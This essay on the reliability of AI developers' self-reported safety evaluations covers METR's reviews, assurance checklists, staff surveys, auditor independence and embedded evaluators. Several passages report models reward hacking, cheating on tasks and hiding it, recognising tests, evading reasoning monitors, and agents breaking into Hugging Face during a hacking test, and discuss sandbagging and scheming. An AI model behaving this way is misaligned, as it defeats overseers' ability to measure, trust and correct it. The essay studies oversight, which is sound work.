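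Error rates are high enough, and logs easy enough to search, that someone who plans to act on an agent's report should nearly always check it first. Asking another agent to repeat the whole study is of limited use because the second agent may fail in the same way. When Kirgis and colleagues gave one of their two questions to GPT-5.6 Sol running in different software, it repeated most of the first agent's failures.

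Combining different kinds of check works better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to judge individual numbers, and it wrongly accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. But of the 129 numbers kept aside for testing, 52 passed both Claude and their matching program, and 51 of those were properly supported, which left 77 for a person to check.

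## Judging safety evaluations that AI developers report themselves

Anyone with the files from an AI agent's study can search them for mistakes, but outsiders rarely get the files behind a company's report on how dangerous its own model is. A safety evaluation checks whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon, or whether it tends to misbehave, such as by deceiving its supervisors. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, developers still did much of this testing in-house in November 2026. The public usually gets some scores and a conclusion, such as that the model has not reached the company's threshold for extra precautions.

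### What a re-run would need

Outsiders can test some safety properties once a model is on sale. Gray Swan, a startup that pays for its own public tests, measured how often models reward hack. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also tests how well safeguards resist chemical and biological misuse.

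Those tests measure the product customers use, but claims about dangerous capabilities usually concern the model without its safeguards. Anthropic offers its most capable model as Fable, which has strict safeguards for hacking and biology, and as Mythos, which has looser ones and goes mainly to vetted organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, an older model called Opus 5 answers instead. An outsider who asks Fable hazardous biology questions might therefore be grading Opus 5's answers.

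To test the model itself, an outsider needs a version that only the developer can supply. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the finished one. Some reports also cover models that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models.

The test questions can be dangerous too. If a test includes a question about how to get past the step where most amateurs fail to grow a pathogen, its answer key is a hazard, and the developer has a good reason to keep it secret.

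Other evaluations are trials with people, which take far more work to repeat than a benchmark. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card on two exercises with 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. If every participant worked the full 16 hours, repeating both exercises would take 512 hours of participants' time, not counting grading.

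### When a low score is good news for the developer

A developer that wants to win on a benchmark will put a lot of work into elicitation, because a better harness raises the score. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same work could produce a result that delays the release, so even an honest team that gets a low score on the first try has little reason to try harder.

Stein-Perlman (2025) collected examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Meta reported weak results on some hacking tests, but when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, but METR had already got 0.51 on the same part from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic had warned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman says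 he picked bad cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. He also thinks Meta's model was not dangerous, although Meta's tests had not shown that.

The number of attempts matters as well. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If a model can break into a certain computer in one attempt out of ten, it scores 10% when the testers allow one attempt, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker can usually try again, so the 65% is closer to what a safety report should measure. In a test for danger, the best of several runs can therefore be the more accurate result to report, even though a developer that published only its best benchmark run would mislead its customers.

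Donahue found that developers' scores run about five points higher than outsiders'. We can infer little from this about safety tests, where developers' scores are more likely to be too low. A low score means little until the report shows how hard the testers tried to raise it.

Even thorough testers may learn little if the model recognises the test. According to Help Net Security, suspicion of being tested appeared in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

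### The assurance checklist

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. Its tests could show what the model did, but not whether OpenAI had trained it in a way that would make the results misleading. METR therefore asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions, which METR called an assurance checklist. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence in the results. The published evaluation left out the checklist's exact wording and some of its details. Lucas Sato of METR said in an online comment that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

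Two months later METR printed a similar checklist in full, in an appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked Anthropic about ten assumptions, including these:

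- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a capability relevant to its safety thresholds.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test at any point in training.
- Anthropic had not penalised the model for mentioning deception or scheming in its written reasoning, which could teach it to leave such thoughts out.
- The model had no surprising features that would make it more dangerous and that METR didn't know about.
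- Anthropic had not withheld any other information that researchers would consider essential.

METR could not have checked most of these assumptions by testing the model. It published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so the public doesn't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

METR tried to verify the checklist answers by interviewing Anthropic employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other employees privately. By the time of the review, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the answers. This is weak evidence, because a single employee would expose a false answer only if they knew about the relevant part of the training and were willing to talk about it.

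Asking for more detail worked better. Anthropic first replied that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR followed up, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the first answer to internal miscommunication. A company's answer can be sincere but wrong because the people who write it depend on colleagues in other teams, as the physicists in the charm experiment did.

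METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. A draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. But METR said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The review is therefore much more useful to a reader who worries that Anthropic reasoned badly or overlooked something than to one who worries that it lied.

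### Two reports on Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 METR reviewed two of Anthropic's safety arguments about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first was another sabotage report. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

One of METR's two main objections concerned the tests of whether the model had harmful goals. Many of these tests used artificial scenarios, some designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. METR expected the model to recognise such scenarios as artificial, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often it did so and how this changed its behaviour. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus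 4.5, though it had not tested and checked the two models in the same way.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR didn't trust to catch a dangerous new ability.

Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's doubts but raised another. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed problems.

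After Anthropic revised the report in March, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review, but it recommends that readers use its review of the February version, which shows what the report was like when METR received it. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was good evidence in March, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that the report alone would have justified the release.

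### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, which might make AI or weapons develop too fast for anyone to control. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to be informative, so the company again relied mainly on the staff survey. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its software and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

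METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults in the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", even though 40% is not very low.

Five of the 16 participants did not choose it at first. Three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so the survey had the same weakness as the safety test in an earlier section whose developer questioned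 only its positive results.

One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Employees read in the survey's title and first lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model required a stricter safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment that the 2025 *Progress Report* summarises, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster.

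Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because research progress could become dangerously fast without full automation. This could happen if AI did all the experiments and programming while people chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR relied instead on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. A reader can accept the conclusion on METR's grounds without accepting that Anthropic had shown it.

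METR wrote two versions of this review too. The original, which METR recommends to readers, lists the missing answer as a significant fault in how Anthropic presented its evidence. The second omits that fault because METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the missing answer. METR also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to the report's description of the improvements to the model's software. These changes would make the report describe the survey more accurately without making the survey better evidence. METR recommended improving the survey itself with more participants, neutral wording and an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%.

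### Whether companies explain their conclusions

In 2025 Stein-Perlman had complained more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. Stein-Perlman could not find out how OpenAI had reached this conclusion, or what result would have changed it.

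He found similar gaps elsewhere. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its biology tests, but mostly didn't say what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

Doing well on a written test is a long way from making a weapon, so strong scores don't prove that a model is dangerous, and Stein-Perlman didn't claim that o3 was. But a developer that dismisses strong scores for this reason is admitting that its test can't show danger, so only a low score would be informative. It still has to say what evidence would convince it that the model is dangerous.

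Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (late 2026) separates two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model at the CB-1 level could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this judgement.

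The passages Mowshowitz quotes about Mythos 5.2, released in November, also give human comparisons and reasons. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing irrelevant papers and overestimating how new an idea was.

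This answers part of Stein-Perlman's complaint, because readers can now see why Anthropic thinks the model falls short and can disagree with the reasons. But Mowshowitz, who agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, says Anthropic should make clear what number would have triggered the threshold. Without a stated number, a company can pass each model because it is only moderately better than the last. The estimate of working days rose by almost 80% between two models released seven weeks apart, and readers can't tell whether the limit is 20 days or 200.

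### The developers' case

Developers have reasons to keep evidence private other than hiding bad news. METR saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and thought the redactions were reasonable, because the missing details would plausibly have helped competitors and told the public little about safety.

In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show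 other developers how to go faster. If so, full disclosure would increase the risk that METR was assessing. The argument has some force, but it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

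Security is a stronger reason to withhold a test when the material is directly dangerous. Publishing a test of weapon-making knowledge could help someone make a weapon. A developer can still show such a test to a few vetted outsiders, so this is a reason to limit access, not to refuse it.

Developers can also say that outside checks are too slow. METR's review of the automated-research argument took from 6 March to 27 April 2026, and its later study took 11 weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks. If each had waited for its own 11-week study, with the studies running one after another, the third would have come out about five months later. In-house testers can also find a weakness while the model is still in training, when it is easier to fix. But a company controls its own schedule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's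 new safety reviews slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. A release date is a reason to publish before a replication is complete, but it doesn't make the result more reliable.

The best evidence in the developers' favour may be that they publish findings that reflect badly on them. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for hacking and its High threshold for speeding up AI research. OpenAI also reported that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. Anthropic disclosed in August that an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed (discussed in ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic also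 raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

A company that reported only what suited it would probably have left some of this out, so such admissions are evidence of honesty. But several also show that the company's tests or safeguards had failed for some time. Anthropic was presumably sincere in what it reported about its classifiers before August, but it was wrong.

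### What safety frameworks promise

A developer could commit in advance to letting third parties repeat its safety evaluations. Readers would then have more reason to believe results that nobody had repeated yet, just as random audits make unaudited reports more reliable. The natural place for this commitment is the developer's safety framework, a published policy on how it will identify and control catastrophic risks.

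*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

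Independent oversight was largely missing. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, which makes a later claim to have stayed below the limit hard to dispute. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

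The scores cover written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Since the study, Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, who would see much more than a reader of its reports. But large developers also have a legal reason to promise little, because a vague framework is difficult to violate and California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks.

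Developers can also change their thresholds between reports. The August *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. The updates may well be improvements, but a reader who compares "not reached" in two reports has to check that both refer to the same threshold.

### Three claims about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model contains a benchmark result, an admission of a dangerous capability and a statement that the model hasn't reached a threshold, and each needs a different response.

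According to the card, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every hacking evaluation reported there. Anthropic has also published a score on its own CVE Rediscovery benchmark, which uses 1,829 security flaws that others had already published. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them with its safeguards off. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so chance is a relatively small concern. The larger concerns are that Anthropic chose the flaws and the harness, and that the training data may have included descriptions of some of the flaws.

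An outsider can't repeat that test exactly without a version of the model that has no safeguards, but a partial check may be possible. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 allow anyone to look for flaws in source code, and according to the card, Opus 5.5 follows the same policy. A researcher could pick 100 flaws published after the model was trained and see how many the model finds. The margin of error would be about eight percentage points, small enough to distinguish 81% from 60%.

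For most purposes, even that isn't necessary. A company deciding how quickly to fix its software can accept that the model finds most known flaws, because it would take the same precautions if the model found only 70% of them. But a customer comparing Opus 5.5 with a rival's model should wait until the same party has tested both.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning it might help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. This conclusion deserves extra weight because it goes against Anthropic's interests: the safeguards that follow from it block some legitimate biology research and annoy customers. Replicating the result would be hazardous and would probably not change what anyone should do.

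As a precaution, a company can treat a model as having a capability without having shown that a real novice would succeed. A regulator can rely on the company's statement when requiring safeguards, but should not cite it as proof that the model has already made such weapons easier to build.

The admission also shouldn't make the reassuring claims around it more credible. The card describes the model's hacking safeguards as about as robust as those of Fable 5.1 and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). The value of that null result depends on how hard people looked. Anthropic's classifier gap lasted for eleven months, so the safeguards are a better target for an outside check than the capability. Organisations such as Gray Swan can attack the safeguards on the released model without hazardous laboratory work.

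The card also states that Anthropic's internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace at which the company improves its models, and that outside testing gave consistent findings.

Six weeks later METR published its 11-week study. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the interval and 2.4 at the top, so the true figure could be above or below two.

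Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's data also included unreleased models, one of which finished training after Anthropic had published the card. The study therefore doesn't show that the card was wrong in September.

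There was little room for confidence that Anthropic's models were below the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed that threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She wrote that, from her reading of the study and of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. When Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold either, Mowshowitz objected that nobody could say so confidently given METR's numbers.

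A reader can accept that Anthropic's measures did not show a doubling in September, but not that the pace was safely below a doubling. A government that would demand stronger precautions at a doubling shouldn't rely on the card. Re-running the public benchmarks would not help the government much, because the uncertainty comes from how to interpret them and from internal evidence that Anthropic has redacted. The government could instead ask Anthropic for its best estimate of the pace, the interval around that estimate, and the value that would have counted as reaching the threshold.

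## When an outside evaluator's report is enough

A reader who accepts an outside evaluator's report is still relying on testimony, either the evaluator's alone or both the evaluator's and the developer's. The outside report helps only if the evaluator would make different mistakes from the developer and has less reason to hide them.

Suppose a developer hires two companies to examine its new model. The first spends two weeks reading the developer's safety report and talking to the people who wrote it. The second gets access to the model and designs its own tests. Neither finds a serious problem. If the developer's team used a weak harness, the first company has accepted scores that are too low, while the second had a chance to notice. The first company's report is still useful because a fresh reader can catch bad reasoning, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. But if both companies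 want the developer's business next year, neither has much reason to look hard for problems.

### Five questions about an evaluator

Before relying on an evaluator's report, a reader should ask:

- Who chose the evaluator, and who paid it?
- What could the evaluator see?
- How long did it have?
- Who could block the report or take things out of it?
- Did the evaluator run its own tests, or read the developer's?

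A developer's right to block a report matters most when no report appears. Take the earlier example of a model with a 20% chance of a dangerous capability, and a test that detects the capability 70% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. An evaluator runs the test, and the developer blocks every report of danger but can't edit reports. After a published all-clear, the model still has about a 7% chance of having the capability, the same as without the veto, because the evaluator would have written the all-clear either way. Now suppose developers send half of their models to an evaluator and never announce which ones. The chance that a model with no published report has the capability is then 29%, up from 20%.

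An all-clear can be weaker evidence when the developer chooses which evaluator's report to publish. If the developer has two evaluators run such a test separately and publishes whichever report is favourable, at least one of them will clear a dangerous model 51% of the time, compared with 30% for a single evaluator. An all-clear then leaves an 11% chance that the model is dangerous. A developer with the right to remove passages from a report can do similar harm by taking out only the worrying evidence.

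### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. For someone deciding whether to rely on it, the terms of METR's work matter as much as the time-horizon numbers discussed earlier.

OpenAI didn't pay for the evaluation. METR doesn't accept compensation for this work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. An organisation that studies the most advanced models can do little without access to them, and developers can withhold that access even from an evaluator that takes no money. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists, 12 were partnerships with developers. For the other three, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

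METR had more access than a customer would. According to METR, OpenAI provided the finished model and the "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, a setup guide for its coding harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire. Because METR reached the models through OpenAI's servers, it had to assume that the model answering was the one it had asked for. The people who tested Reflection 70B on a private server had to assume the same, though OpenAI would have had far more to lose by cheating. In its account, METR doesn't say how long the evaluation took.

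METR ran its own tests, but Sol cheated so often that METR didn't consider any of the resulting estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A reader who cites METR's conclusion as an independent check is therefore still relying partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

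The weakest point is OpenAI's control over publication. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or their tone in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

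The evaluation can still be useful despite that warning. A company choosing a model for programming can reasonably accept METR's judgement that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, since a mistake would do little harm. A regulator checking whether OpenAI had respected its own threshold would need an evaluator whose conclusions OpenAI could not block.

METR also raised a concern about how to interpret reports of misbehaviour. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this fairly reassuring, because a company that catches such incidents would probably catch worse ones. If a future model showed fewer incidents, however, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. No test of the finished model can determine which happened, so an evaluator would need deep access to the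 company's internal systems.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when companies being audited no longer choose and pay their auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of plants. The new system assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them from a central fund, so auditors no longer competed for the plants' business. Other inspectors then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a step called a back-check. Plants outside the group kept the old system.

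Under the old system, auditors often reported that a plant met the legal limit when a repeated measurement showed that it didn't. Auditors working under the new rules made far fewer of these false reports, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Plants were assigned to the new rules at random, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain these results. But the rules changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

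Current practice in AI resembles the old system in Gujarat. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Developers also pay some evaluators. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025.

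A central fund would be the easiest of the reforms to copy. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could hire the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can do this work. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and a field this small will have many such connections. A board could still draw at random from the two or three evaluators qualified for a job.

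Back-checks would work for some AI evaluations and not others. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, and everybody agreed on what the reading meant. A second evaluator could likewise re-run a random tenth of a hacking test, but couldn't re-measure whether a model is unlikely to turn against its developer, because there is no agreed way to measure that. In that case, a back-check could establish only whether the first evaluator had described the evidence correctly.

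The effect on honesty might also be smaller in AI. Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants for their income, whereas a nonprofit such as METR is funded by donations and would lose its reputation if it covered for a developer. The experiment is better evidence about commercial evaluators that hope for repeat business.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers could judge these differences more easily if evaluators graded their own reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor relies less on what the company says and examines more of the company.

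| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The conclusions about that system are sound if the company's information was right |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The conclusions cover the company's practices as well as its models, but still depend partly on its honesty |
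| AAL-3 | Assumes still less, and examines the relevant systems and processes more fully | Less could have gone wrong unnoticed, but some deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Examines enough to expose any deception that would change the findings | The company did not mislead the auditor about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. METR's evaluation of Sol seems closest to AAL-1, since it covered one model and relied on OpenAI's answers and scores.

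Therefore, no evaluator can currently satisfy a reader whose main worry is that the developer is lying. METR admitted this limit in its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report.

An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues, as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw the findings automatically if those conditions stop holding. A reader of the Sol report in November should at least check whether OpenAI was still selling the version that METR tested in June.

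Some of their other proposals address the problems seen in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. A separate body would audit the auditors, as a kind of permanent back-check, and could revoke their accreditation.

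Several of the paper's authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more auditing, so their claim that the world needs many more auditors calls for caution. Their interest is less of a reason to doubt the scale, because the scale implies that current audits, including their own, fall well short of the top.

### The September 2026 proposals

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company during training and deployment, with nearly the same access as an employee. Interest grew in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators in.

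Tests of a finished model could not have prevented that attack, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for starting tests earlier. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

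The promises left open what access "close to an employee's" would mean. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with five demands:

- Evaluators should be independent and keep full control over what they write. A developer may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find.
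- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. The developer may remove only certain kinds of sensitive information, through a process with a time limit.
- A developer may not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, and they should be confident of keeping their funding.
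- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks, including private conversations with staff. The main exception is customers' data.

Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic seems to break the first condition. But even an arrangement that met all five would be weaker than the Gujarat reforms in one respect, because the developer could still choose and pay its evaluators. With a fixed fee, evaluators earn no more for a favourable finding, but they may still hope it will win them another contract. The promise of secure funding reduces that incentive only if someone other than the developer is responsible for providing the money.

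Apollo proposed organising the work around specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the developer make safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or falsify them. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer in pursuit of its own goals. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

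1. Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect it.

One attempt in the logs would disprove a claim such as the third, but how far finding none supports it depends on how reliably the monitoring detects attempts, which is the subject of the fourth claim. If the monitors catch 60% of attempts and the model made one, there is a 40% chance that they missed it. If the model has learned to leave such plans out of its written reasoning, they might miss every attempt. A reader should therefore give little weight to a favourable finding on the third claim unless the evaluator also reached one on the fourth.

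With this design, readers can see which claims the evaluator confirmed, refuted or could not assess, which is an advantage over a general review. But the evaluator may not look at anything outside the list. For example, none of Apollo's four claims concerns whether the developer kept its promises about security.

Access only gives an evaluator the opportunity to collect evidence. An evaluator could spend a year at the company, read everything and publish a single sentence, and the public would have only that sentence and the evaluator's reputation to judge the result by. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

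Ajeya Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to pass them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public. She doubts that anyone can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that others can't examine.

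Brundage and colleagues think public evidence can't be enough, because many of the details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors can work from confidential records, but they apply established accounting rules. A trusted auditor's word may be enough when the method is equally settled, as in checking that a reported score matches the logs. Cotra has the better argument when experts still disagree about what the evidence means, because a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell which side it came from.

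### What embedded evaluators have done so far

METR had tried parts of the idea before the September promises. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it about a month of access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR could tell readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few cases noted in the report.

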